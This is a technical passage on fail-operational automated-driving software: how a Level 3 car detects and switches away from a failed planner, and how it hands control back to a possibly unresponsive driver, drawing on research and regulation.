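Mercedes-Benz has published more about hardware than about software. Its safety report *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) lists redundancy in sensing, computation, steering, braking, power supply and communication inside the vehicle. The text dates from February 2019, before the system went on sale. The system uses two independent methods, satellite positioning and landmarks on a detailed map, to avoid operating outside its approved roads. The company states that the car can still make emergency manoeuvres while it stops itself after a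 malfunction. A car that only followed a stored path could not do that, so some perception and planning must keep working after the failure.

Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) adds that the battery, steering motor, wheel speed sensors and data calculation algorithms are duplicated. It is not clear from either document whether the duplicate algorithms are copies or separately written programs, which determines whether the duplicate would keep working at the odd junction. Neither document shows how the channels divide the work or which one decides.

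Suppliers offer the asymmetric pattern ready-made. TrustMotion's *Fail-operational architecture for highly automated driving unveiled* describes a "doer" computer and a "fallback" computer for Levels 3 and 4, presented by TTTech Auto and the chipmaker Infineon. It is a product announcement and does not show that any Level 3 car on sale has used the combination.

*Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, a post by Soares on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, describes the newest Mercedes architecture, which runs an end-to-end AI driving stack alongside a classical one. In the end-to-end stack, a learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. Programs built this differently are less likely to share a coding fault but more likely to produce conflicting decisions. Nvidia calls the architecture ready for Level 4. WardsAuto reports that the new S-Class comes with a Level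 2 system in the United States, so for now the driver there has to supervise the system and resolve any conflict.

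## Detecting faults, switching over and restarting while driving

The motorway car now has a main planner, a fallback that can drive for half a minute, and a checker for each. When the main planner fails, the software must send the fallback's paths to the steering before the car leaves its lane. To do this, it has to detect the failure, isolate the failed planner, select a replacement, transfer control to it and continue driving.

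Isolating the failed program is the easiest step to forget. A planner that has stopped sending paths may only be stuck, and if it recovers a second later, it could send a path calculated for a place the car has already passed. The selector therefore has to ignore the planner from the moment it switches over, and another program has to end the planner's process because a faulty program may be unable to end itself.

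### A budget of 300 milliseconds

The earlier estimate gave the fallback half a second to take over. The steering needs some of that time to respond, so suppose the engineers allow the software 300 ms. The main planner sends a path every 50 ms, and the fallback is already running, but slowly. In the worst case the planner crashes just after sending a path:

| Step | What happens | Time | Distance travelled so far at 130 km/h |
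|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Two paths in a row fail to arrive, and a check that runs every 10 ms registers this | 110 ms | 4.0 m |
| Isolate | The selector stops accepting the planner's messages | 10 ms | 4.3 m |
| Select | The selector confirms that the fallback is running and its last path is sound | 20 ms | 5.1 m |
| Transfer | The fallback speeds up to its full rate and loads the latest data | 60 ms | 7.2 m |
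| Continue | The fallback calculates a new path and the steering starts to follow it | 100 ms | 10.8 m |

These times are invented but realistic. On the 1,000-metre bend, a car whose wheels straightened for 300 ms would drift about 13 centimetres, including the drift while it stops moving sideways.

The budget covers only a planner that goes silent, since recognising a wrong path usually takes longer.

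### Monitors, and what gets past them

Most monitoring starts with a watchdog and the regular signal it checks for, known as a heartbeat. Other monitors look at the program's timing, the order of its steps, its messages or the path itself, and each has a blind spot:

| Monitor | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and watchdog | The planner crashes | The planning calculation hangs while another part of the program keeps sending the heartbeat |
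| Deadline check | A path takes 120 ms to calculate instead of 40 ms | The planner finishes a wrong path on time |
| Execution-order check | The planner sends a path without running its collision test | The collision test runs, but on an old list of vehicles |
| Message counter | The network repeats an old message or loses one | A new message with the right number contains an old path |
| Checksum | Interference changes a bit on the way to the steering | The path was already wrong when the planner calculated the checksum |
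| Plausibility check | The path has a radius of 200 metres, which at 130 km/h means 6.5 m/s² sideways | A smooth path leads through a lorry that the sensors missed |

Engineers can reduce some of these blind spots with little effort. For example, if the planner sends its heartbeat only after completing a planning cycle, the heartbeat also stops when a calculation hangs.

Plausibility checks vary a lot in difficulty. A few lines of code can test whether a path starts at the car's position, continues the previous path and avoids bends the car can't follow. But a path that curves gently the wrong way, into a barrier, passes all three tests. To catch that error, the checker needs its own estimate of where the lane is.

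The middleware, the layer of software that connects programs on a car's computers, determines how much of this a developer gets ready-made. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (Hegerath, Klüner and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 requirements, collected from nine software architects at the supplier ZF, with the documentation of the two platforms. AUTOSAR Adaptive, a car industry standard, met 23 of them, including heartbeat, deadline and execution-order monitoring. ROS 2, an open-source platform from robotics, met 13, but none of the four on watchdogs. Many published switchover experiments run on ROS 2, so the researchers had to build fault detection themselves or leave it out.

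Some research cars rely on each software module to report its own condition. In *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), every module checks for missing or invalid inputs and reports its state at regular intervals. A watchdog combines the reports, and a state machine then chooses between a gentle stop and a hard one. This is a sensible way to find local problems because each module has the most direct access to its own inputs. It works less well when a module's fault also affects its report, so the software also triggers a hard stop if the car strays too far sideways from its intended path, whatever the modules report.

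### False alarms

A monitor that reacts to the first late message will switch away from healthy planners. Engineers therefore use debouncing, which means waiting until a fault has lasted for a set time or occurred a set number of times. Suppose a healthy planner is late in 1 of every 1,000 cycles, at random:

| Missing paths before the car switches | Worst detection time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
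| 1 | 60 ms | 72 an hour |
| 2 | 110 ms | 1 in 14 hours |
| 3 | 160 ms | 1 in 14,000 hours |

Waiting for two missing paths fits the 300 ms budget, but a false alarm every 14 hours would be intolerable because each one makes the car ask the user to take over. Waiting for a third nearly solves the problem but takes another 50 ms. The engineers could also reduce how often the planner is late. If it were late in only 1 of 10,000 cycles, waiting for two missing paths would give one false alarm in about 1,400 hours.

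The table is too optimistic if late cycles come in groups. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) accept a response-time limit that their software exceeds about once every ten seconds, because they consider the next cycle very likely to be on time. But they also name traffic density as a cause of delays, and dense traffic lasts much longer than the tenth of a second until the next cycle, so that cycle may be late too. A carmaker would need to measure how often several late cycles occur in a row on busy roads.

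A single cause can also set off many alarms. For example, a short voltage dip might disturb a camera, the network and the planner at the same time. AUTOSAR Adaptive lets developers link such errors, so the car can react once to the dip instead of separately to each symptom.

### Autoware's handler

Autoware, an open-source software package for automated driving, includes a handler called *mrm_handler* that selects a minimal risk manoeuvre. The handler runs ten times a second and bases its selection on a regular message listing which kinds of driving and stopping are currently available. If no message arrives for 0.5 seconds, the handler orders an emergency stop. It gives the program that carries out the manoeuvre 0.01 seconds to reply.

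According to Autoware's *Fail-safe* documentation, a command selector then passes on the manoeuvre's commands in place of the normal ones. A comfortable stop can change to an emergency stop, but not the reverse. This rule prevents an intermittent fault from making the car brake hard, ease off and brake hard again.

The default settings would not suit the motorway car. After half a second of silence, up to 0.1 seconds more could pass before the handler next runs, so the car could travel for up to 0.6 seconds, or 22 metres, before it begins to react. It would then stop, whereas a Level 3 car would have to keep driving and ask the user to take over. Autoware's documentation describes an interface for that request, but the default software does not provide it.

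### Hot, warm and cold standby

How long the transfer takes depends mostly on what the backup was doing beforehand.

| | Hot standby | Warm standby | Cold standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | Runs at full rate, and the selector ignores its output | Is loaded, and runs slowly or waits | Is switched off |
| Delay after detection | About one cycle | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Seconds to tens of seconds |
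| Computing cost | Same as when driving | Full memory, little calculation | Almost none |
| Data | Current | Up to one slow cycle old | Missing, or from a stored copy |

A fallback that updates its path only twice a second may hold a path that is half a second old, and at about 130 km/h the car moves 18 metres in that time. The delay matters less if every data item has a time stamp and the fallback corrects for the car's own movement, but it cannot correct for another vehicle that has just begun to change lanes.

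Dehler and colleagues at Ulm University measured the difference between two of these arrangements. Their test car receives its paths from a server over a mobile network and can switch back to an onboard planner. In simulation, switching back took 95.76 ms on average when the onboard planner was loaded but inactive, and 53.69 ms when it was already running at a low rate. These averages come from 30 switches, so they are a poor guide to the worst case. A fast switch also doesn't guarantee that the car reacts quickly. With the planner on board, the simulated software needed up to 319 ms in 99 per cent of runs to react to an object that suddenly appeared.

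The Ulm car warms up its onboard planner when traffic becomes tight. In eight test drives, Dehler and colleagues counted six occasions when this gave the planner time to prepare and four when traffic became dangerous without first becoming tight. Planners usually crash without warning, so the motorway car has to keep its fallback hot or warm whenever Level 3 is on.

### What the standby has to know

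A fallback that starts with no information might spend its first second finding out where it is. To take over within 300 ms it needs at least:

- The car's position, heading, speed and steering angle.
- The vehicles nearby and how they are moving, which the software can only work out from several sensor readings.
- The current manoeuvre. A car halfway through a lane change cannot simply hold the lane, because it is in two lanes.
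- The last valid path, so that the new one does not start with a jerk.
- Whether a transition demand is running, and since when. A fallback that restarted the clock would make the 10-second wait longer than the engineers planned.

The main planner could copy all this to the fallback many times a second. This takes few resources and gives both programs the same picture of the road, but they also share any mistake in it. If the fallback receives the list that the planner corrupted at the odd junction, it may crash as well, which defeats the purpose of writing a separate program.

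Alternatively, the fallback can build its own picture from its own sensors, but this needs more computing power. A reasonable compromise is to copy only the few items that the fallback cannot observe, such as the manoeuvre and the time of the transition demand, and to check that each value is possible. The fallback can calculate the rest. It could also compare its own position estimate with the copied one, since a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong.

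Another method is to replay recent sensor data through the backup program. This avoids copying corrupted memory, but the replayed data can still include an input that makes the program fail. The most detailed recent experiment uses this method.

### Two computers and a third on demand

In the dissertation *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2025), Stoffel tries to get the benefit of three computers while running only two. Both computers run the same program. After each cycle, they each reduce their result to a short code called a hash, which changes if even one bit of the result differs. Small voting programs on the two computers then exchange and compare the hashes.

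If the hashes differ, one result must be wrong, but comparing them cannot show which. A third computer, which has the same program loaded and paused, wakes the program, fetches the stored inputs and repeats the calculation. The computer whose hash matches the third is correct. A voter then ends the faulty copy, and the third computer takes its place. Meanwhile, the faulty copy restarts, checks which input the third computer processed last and resumes from there.

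One spare computer can hold paused copies of many programs. Stoffel estimates that driving software that fills ten computers would need 21 computers with this method, compared with 30 for ordinary triple redundancy.

Stoffel tested it on three Nvidia car computers linked by Ethernet, and simulated faults by altering a hash. The first test program calculated pi to a million digits. The second was a neural network that finds lane markings, run first on recorded images and then in a Freightliner truck with two cameras. Comparing the hashes typically added about 2 ms per cycle for the pi program and up to 6 ms for lane detection on the bench. In the truck it added up to 14 ms, mainly because the timers on the two computers were not synchronised. The system completed all 1,000 cycles of each test.

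Handling a fault took much longer, up to 3.2 seconds for lane detection. At 80 km/h the truck covers 71 metres in that time, and the motorway car at 130 km/h would cover 116. Waking the paused program took 1.2 seconds because the operating system had moved its data out of fast memory. The neural network then took 0.8 seconds to process its first image, instead of the usual 0.09, because it reserved graphics memory only when that image arrived. Both delays look avoidable. The program could reserve the graphics memory when it starts, as Stoffel suggests, and process an occasional image to keep its data in fast memory.

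Something else has to steer during those seconds, and Stoffel proposes a simple safety controller that follows the last valid path and brakes at 3 m/s². He calculates that a truck 50 metres behind a car that brakes fully would hit it without this early braking, but would stop 4.6 metres short with it. He also notes that Ford's hands-free system lets a driver close their eyes for about ten seconds before it brakes lightly. That comparison is weak because Ford's software keeps driving during those seconds, while the truck's lane detection is not working.

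The larger limitation for the motorway car is that the method is designed for random hardware faults. It compares results bit by bit, so it needs three copies of the same program. It would not help at the odd junction, because all three copies would produce the same wrong result.

### Measured switchover times

Stoffel also reviews earlier experiments. Kugele and colleagues switched between two computers that were both already sending data, and later used a fallback in the cloud. Oszwald and colleagues moved trajectory planning to a second computer, and Liu and colleagues restarted software packaged in containers. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception* (2026) describes a newer test from mobile robotics, in which researchers jammed a robot's radio connection and measured how quickly it recovered.

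| Experiment | Backup | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kugele and colleagues, two local computers | Hot | 16.8 ms on average, 41.5 ms at most |
| Dehler and colleagues, return to onboard planner | Warm | 54 ms on average |
| Dehler and colleagues, return to onboard planner | Loaded but inactive | 96 ms on average |
| Kugele and colleagues, fallback in the cloud | Hot | 131 ms on average, 181 ms at most |
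| Jammed robot | Switch at the network layer | 141 ms on average |
| Oszwald and colleagues, trajectory planning | Second computer | 147 ms at most in 6,000 runs |
| Stoffel, lane detection | Loaded but paused | 3.2 s at most |
| Liu and colleagues, containers | Hot | 45 s |
| Liu and colleagues, containers | Cold | 70 s |

The times are not directly comparable, because each experiment used different start and end points. Several, including those of Kugele and Oszwald, switched off the main program and timed how long the backup took to take over, without testing for wrong results. Stoffel's 3.2 seconds includes the time taken to identify which computer was wrong.

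Liu's hot standby was already running, but it took longer to take over than most of the other backups combined. The management software took 14 seconds to detect that a computer had gone down and another 30 to confirm it. Those settings are tolerable in a data centre, but in a car, keeping a backup running wastes computing power if detection is that slow.

In the robot experiment, the faster switch also made steering more accurate, cutting the robot's path error by 78.9 per cent compared with letting the software reconnect in the usual way. The experiment used one small robot and one type of jammer, so the percentage will not carry over to a car.

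### Restarting, moving and shedding software

Once the fallback is driving, the car has no further backup until the main planner is running again. Restarting the planner's process is usually the quickest way to restore it. Stoffel cites a test in which restarting one program of an older Autoware version took 1.6 seconds on average. Restarting the whole computer also clears faults in its operating system, but normally takes longer and interrupts everything else running on it. Both kinds of restart take longer than 300 ms, so the car still needs the fallback to drive in the meantime.

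A restart can also disrupt the programs that are still working. In one of Stoffel's tests, the sender took 20 seconds to detect that a program was gone, and kept sending it data until then. That data and the stored inputs for the third computer together overloaded the network switch. Traffic stopped for about a second at a time, and some comparisons between the remaining computers took almost two seconds. Engineers therefore need to test the recovery under full network load and limit how much network capacity it may use.

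If a computer is damaged, its software has to move to another one. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (2025) describes an automated driving system that can fall back on a laptop. When one of its main computers fails, the system stops a working planner on the other to make room for the program that communicates with the vehicle, and starts planning and control on the laptop. Some searches for a suitable arrangement of the software reached a one-hour limit, so engineers would have to run them before the journey.

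A car can also make room for critical programs by shutting down less important ones. In *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023) simulated cars in which each critical program has a passive copy on another computer. Less important programs use the computing time reserved for the copy until a failure, when they shut down and the copy starts. With a balanced mix of critical and other programs, this needed 80 per cent less extra computing capacity than running every copy all the time. The critical programs stayed as reliable as before, but the others became less reliable.

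The saving comes from not running the copies, so a passive planner would probably start too late for the motorway car. The approach could work as a second stage, after a small hot fallback has taken over within 300 ms. The car would then shut down programs such as video streaming and data collection to start another planner as its backup. Weiss and colleagues likewise restore lost redundancy after a failure. They also warn against preparing a separate plan for every combination of failed computers, because the number of plans doubles with each added computer. Ten computers need 1,024 plans, and adding a program means recalculating all of them.

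### When the switchover itself goes wrong

If the cable between the two planning computers breaks, the main planner still works and keeps driving. The fallback's computer stops receiving heartbeats, just as it would if the main planner had crashed, so it starts sending commands too. If the steering accepts both sets of commands, it may follow one path for 50 ms and the other for the next 50. Computer engineers call this split brain. Two computers alone cannot resolve it, because neither can tell whether the other has crashed or the cable has broken.

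One remedy is a single selector close to the steering that accepts commands from only one source. Another is to let several devices agree on which is in charge. Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues (2025) developed such a leader election method for automated driving, designed to keep working after any single failure, including a broken network link. They used formal verification, a mathematical check of every possible sequence of events, because ordinary tests can miss a rare order of messages. In simulation, a car using the method stopped within its lane on a bend. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, from BMW and the University of Stuttgart, similarly checks the switchover logic for unintended states. Such proofs are useful but cover only the failures in the model, and the guarantee Kambe and colleagues aimed for does not extend to a second simultaneous failure.

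Restarting can also lead to repeated crashes. The planner crashes at the junction with the unusual lane layout, restarts after 1.6 seconds, resumes control, reads the same layout and crashes again. Each cycle includes two switchovers, either of which can fail. The simplest protection is to count restarts and stop after one or two. A restarted planner should also run for a while with its output ignored before anything depends on it.

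The fallback may also have failed before the main planner does. Suppose a fallback fails unnoticed once in 10,000 hours on average. If nothing tests it during 1,000 hours of Level 3 driving, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will not work when the car needs it. If the car tests it at the start of every one-hour journey, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. A heartbeat is not a sufficient test, because a fallback with a blocked camera can still send one. A better test is to have the fallback calculate real paths and run them through its checker. The car could also test switching to the fallback while parked, since the selector may have failed too.

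### Whether the car may carry on after a restart

If the main planner restarts cleanly and its checker accepts every path, the car appears fully recovered, and there is a case for cancelling the transition demand. Handing over to a driver who was reading is risky, and so is stopping on a motorway. If the fault was a bit in memory flipped by a stray particle, the restart has removed it completely. Stoffel's design returns to normal operation for this reason, and could then handle further faults indefinitely, provided that no second fault occurs during a recovery.

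Autoware also returns to normal once the abnormality is gone. Its handler has a setting that prevents this, but it is off by default. Another setting prevents a return once an emergency has lasted five seconds. The documentation does not explain how the two settings work together.

The argument for continuing to drive after a restart is much weaker when a software fault caused the crash, because restarting does not correct the code. A planner that crashes once in 1,000 hours has a 1 in 60,000 chance of crashing in any given minute. If only 1 in 100 restarted planners crashed again within a minute, the risk in that minute would be 600 times higher than usual. The car also cannot tell during the drive whether a particle or a software fault caused the planner to crash.

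Regulation 157 requires a transition demand after a planner crash, and ISO 26262 has no rule on whether a successful restart may cancel it. The safest policy for the motorway car is probably to continue the transition demand and keep the restarted planner as a backup that drives only if the fallback also fails. After the journey, Level 3 should stay off until somebody has read the fault record, or at least until the car has passed a full self-test. If debouncing has filtered out a single late path, the car can drive on, because the software never treated the delay as a failure. The car should still record the event, since a planner that is late more and more often may be about to fail.

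## Handing over to the driver, and continuing when there is no response

While the fallback drives the motorway car, other software has to hand control back to the user. It checks whether the user is available, issues the transition demand, escalates it, detects a deliberate takeover and releases control. The car has to check availability the whole time Level 3 is on, or it might detect that the user is asleep only after the planner has crashed.

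### Judging whether the user is available

Under Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a user counts as unavailable unless at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds indicate otherwise, such as a blink, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver operates. If the signs are missing, the car warns the user at once and issues a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning. If the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues the demand without that delay.

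If the user loses consciousness just after blinking and turning a page, the software can treat those signs as proof of availability for another 30 seconds. The warning can then last 15 seconds, and the transition demand has to run for at least 10. The car could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts to stop. A carmaker may make the system react sooner, but a stricter monitor will also disturb more people who are only reading.

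Every signal can mislead:

| Signal | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | The user is watching the road | People can stare at the road while thinking about something else |
| Eyelids | The user is awake | A reader looking down can seem asleep, and sunglasses hide the eyes |
| Posture | The user can reach the controls | A headrest and belt can hold a sleeper upright |
| Hands | The user is holding the wheel | A knee or an attached weight can pass for a hand |
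| Seat | Somebody is sitting there | So can a heavy bag |
| Belt | The user is in place | The belt may be buckled behind the user's back |
| Heart rate | The user is alert | It can rise while the brain is still half asleep |

The last row comes from *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 24 people slept in a driving simulator and were woken by a takeover request. After deeper sleep, their heart rate went up, but so did the slow brain waves typical of sleep. A monitor that used a fast pulse as a sign of readiness would have wrongly classed these people as ready to drive.

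Combining signals helps only if they fail independently. Gaze, eyelids and head position usually come from the same camera, so low sun can spoil all three. A seat sensor or a touch sensor in the wheel gives less information about the user's state, but it doesn't depend on the light.

### Issuing and escalating the demand

Besides the 10-second wait and the stronger warning after 4 seconds, Regulation 157 requires the car's own screens to suspend films and games when the demand to take over starts. This interruption is a useful warning, but it won't alert a driver who is reading a paper book. If the planner has crashed, another component has to send the message to the screen's computer.

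The software can log that it sent a warning, but not that anybody noticed. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added a peppermint scent to the sound of a Level 3 takeover request in a simulator. An experimenter released the scent on cue. People reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials when the cue came at the same time as the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when it came three seconds earlier. The study is small and exploratory, with 33 usable trials from 18 people, and nobody measured when the scent reached them. Light and sound travel much faster than scent, but a driver wearing headphones may still miss a chime.

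In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeovers improve with more warning time up to a point and then get worse. Users may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. This could work well when the car is approaching a motorway exit. After a planner crash, however, the time available depends on what the fallback can do, not on how long the driver needs.

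### Recognising a deliberate takeover

A hand on the wheel may mean that the user is taking over, or only that the user is sitting up. Under Regulation 157, the response depends on what else the user does:

| The user | The system |
|---|---|
| Steers firmly while holding the wheel | Releases control |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system | Releases control |
| Brakes without holding the wheel | Lets the user brake, keeps steering and issues a transition demand |
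| Takes the wheel after a demand and looks at the road | Releases control |
| Takes the wheel after a demand but still looks at a phone | Keeps driving |
| Switches on the indicator | Issues a transition demand |
| Steers towards an imminent collision | May weaken or suppress the steering input |

The rule in the third row prevents an accident that could happen when a user brakes without holding the wheel. A user who wakes suddenly may brake hard with a book still in both hands. In the simulator study *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake handed over both steering and speed. Under that rule, a user who braked this way on a motorway bend would leave the car with nobody steering.

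If the fallback stops steering abruptly on the bend, the user has to supply the steering force at once, so Regulation 157 allows the steering support to fade out. It forbids the car from dropping automatically into a Level 2 mode, where the user might believe the car was still driving itself. Emergency braking stays on, so it should not run on the same computer as the failed planner.

### How long people take

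The largest body of evidence is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions. Takeover time ran from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79.

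Conditions made a large difference:

| Condition | Change in the average time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or a vibration instead of a light alone | −1.41 s |

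The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of the time budget suggests that people often take over slowly because they have time to. The average of 19.79 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so a designer can learn little from it about how fast those people could have taken over, though quite a lot about what they do when nothing seems urgent.

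If the fallback is driving smoothly on a motorway, the user may take over more slowly because the situation may not seem urgent. In the meta-analysis, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency.

For safety, the slowest takeovers matter more than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that Eriksson and Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in noncritical takeovers.

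The share of drivers who need much longer than average depends a good deal on how takeover times are distributed. In one study listed by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading before a low-urgency takeover took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times are skewed towards the slow end. With a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, about 1 driver in 80 would need more than 10 seconds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 with a symmetrical bell curve. If holding a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average and the spread grew in proportion, the log-normal figure would be about 1 in 18. Such growth in the spread is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation.

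The results of these calculations depend on which curve one picks, so nobody should put them in a safety case. But they do show that an average of 2.72 seconds is little help in predicting who will miss a 10-second limit.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Liang and colleagues distinguish the moment when drivers physically return to the controls from their first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10 per cent. Getting the hands back on the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time across situations, but the time drivers need to work out what to do varies much more.

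Many experiments still measure takeover time only until the driver's first response. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, people had 5 seconds' notice, and timing ended when they pressed a takeover button. *Highly automated driving* gave people who might be reading 8 seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. A button press shows that the user is awake and has understood the request, but not that they have noticed nearby traffic, such as a lorry in the next lane.

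Evidence from real roads suggests that the difference is large. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, report earlier findings that people respond faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still with practice. They also cite a study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road as they would in normal driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 540 metres in 15 seconds.

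Wang and Zhou recorded 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 systems in everyday driving and reviewed 6,206 of them closely. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, that minimum came an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and nearly two thirds of those who braked or steered had started before the system disengaged. A Level 3 user who had been reading a book would be unlikely to do better.

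Tomzig and colleagues found a similar gap after sleep. People woken from deeper sleep made more driving errors, but the trend in their takeover times was not statistically significant. A system that measured only how quickly they pressed the button would have missed most of the problem.

### What simulators cannot show

The sleepers in that experiment were allowed to sleep, in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees, after about four hours' sleep the night before. They knew that a request to take over would come, had 30 seconds to respond, and took over on a straight, empty road. The result is useful for understanding what happens after a driver wakes, but it provides little evidence about how often Level 3 users will fall asleep against the rules, or how those who do will cope with dense traffic.

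Illness is even harder to test because researchers can't induce a stroke in a volunteer. An actor can slump over the wheel to test the camera, but this only tests the kind of slump the engineers anticipated.

The largest gap in the experiments is probably long uneventful use. Experiments have to produce a takeover within an hour or two, so participants expect one, and repeated trials make them faster. If the planner crashes once in 1,000 hours and somebody uses Level 3 for 200 hours a year, they will go five years between these failures on average. In the meantime they will have practised on roadworks and tunnels, where the takeover demand comes in good time and nothing has failed.

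On-road studies have not closed this gap. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, took 30 people onto a German motorway in a Mercedes with Drive Pilot, but all of them were new to Level 3. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself in traffic jams while a hidden driver controlled it. The assessors mostly kept watching the road, although they were free to look away. One would expect this from driving assessors in their first hours with a new system, but it may not last through months of regular commuting.

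### When nobody responds

An unresponsive user is a very different problem depending on whether the driving system still works:

| Driving system | User | What has to keep working after the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Takes over | Everything already does |
| Healthy | Does not respond | Everything already does, and the car can choose when and where to stop |
| Planner has failed | Takes over within 10 s | The fallback, for up to 10 s, and the handover |
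| Planner has failed | Does not respond | The fallback, for about 28 s, including the whole stop |

Mercedes-Benz describes the case in the second row. If the driver does not react to increasingly urgent prompts, for instance because of a severe health problem, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. This needs good software but no redundancy, because all the sensors and the main planner are available. The car may wait longer than 10 seconds if there is a better place to stop further ahead.

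The last row sets the availability requirement. The fallback has to do everything the car would do without the failure, but with fewer sensors and usually no further backup. A designer who planned only for users who respond could build a fallback that holds the lane for 10 seconds and then stops controlling the car.

In a large fleet, a planner crash can coincide with an unresponsive user often enough to matter. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 200 hours a year at Level 3, their planners crash once in 1,000 hours, and 1 user in 80 fails to take over within 10 seconds. The fleet then has 20,000 planner crashes a year, and in 250 of them nobody takes over in time. Even if the planner crashed a hundred times less often, this would happen two or three times a year. The calculation assumes that the two events are independent, which a shared fault can easily make false.

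### When the fault reaches the camera or the warnings

If the driver camera's software runs on the same computer as the planner, one computer crash may disable both. The fallback then cannot detect whether the user is asleep. It should prepare to stop as if the user were asleep, because this does very little harm if the user is awake.

An alert user can still take over without the camera by steering firmly, braking while holding the wheel or using the off switch. But the steering force needed normally depends on how attentive the user is, which the car estimates from gaze and head movement. Without a camera, the engineers have to choose a fixed force. It has to be high enough that a sleeper's arm falling on the wheel doesn't switch the system off, but low enough that the user can override the fallback without a struggle.

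Losing the warnings is worse, because a user who is reading and gets no warning is as unresponsive as one who has fainted. If only the display fails, a chime or a vibrating seat can replace it and will probably work better. If the display and the loudspeaker share a power supply or an audio computer with the planner, the user may get no warning at all. The fallback therefore needs at least one way to alert the user that does not depend on the failed parts, such as a tug on the seat belt. It also needs to check that the warning reached the user, because waiting 10 seconds for a response to a warning that was never delivered only uses up time.

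Early warning cannot replace these measures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars at the limits of their steering functions. Their takeover requests came about half a second before the cars left the lane, which is too little time for a driver to take over with any plausible driver monitor or display.

### May a designer count on the driver?

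Engineers disagree about whether ISO 26262's controllability rating should take into account a Level 3 user who is allowed to look away. A rating of C2 means between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, and C3 means fewer than 90 per cent could. For the motorway car, C2 leads to ASIL C and C3 to ASIL D.

The case for counting on the user to take over starts from the definition of Level 3, which makes the user responsible for the fallback. Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021), in *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, a guide from a large European research project, write that if a Level 3 driver can take over at any time, the stopping strategy "could be very simple". The car also checks that the user is available, and most people in the experiments responded within a few seconds. Rating every user as unable to take over ignores that evidence and makes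 the system more expensive, perhaps so expensive that nobody builds it.

However, Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz told Autonomous Vehicle International that drivers who are allowed to disengage cannot be expected to detect time-critical situations and take over. UN Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, which covers Level 2 systems, supports this view, stating that only higher levels of automation may let the driver disengage, because only they can manage the situations they are designed for without the driver's input. It seems odd to let drivers look away because the system doesn't need their input, and then count on that input in the hazard analysis. TU Dresden (2022) reported from a study with the testing company DEKRA that people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely after technical malfunctions.

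The strongest objection is probably a more technical one. The rating has to leave out the system's own safety mechanisms, and a user who takes over after 5 seconds relies on two of them, the warning and the fallback that steers in the meantime. Without them, the car on the bend leaves its lane while the user is still reading. The earlier rating of C3 for the loss of the planner therefore holds whichever side one takes.

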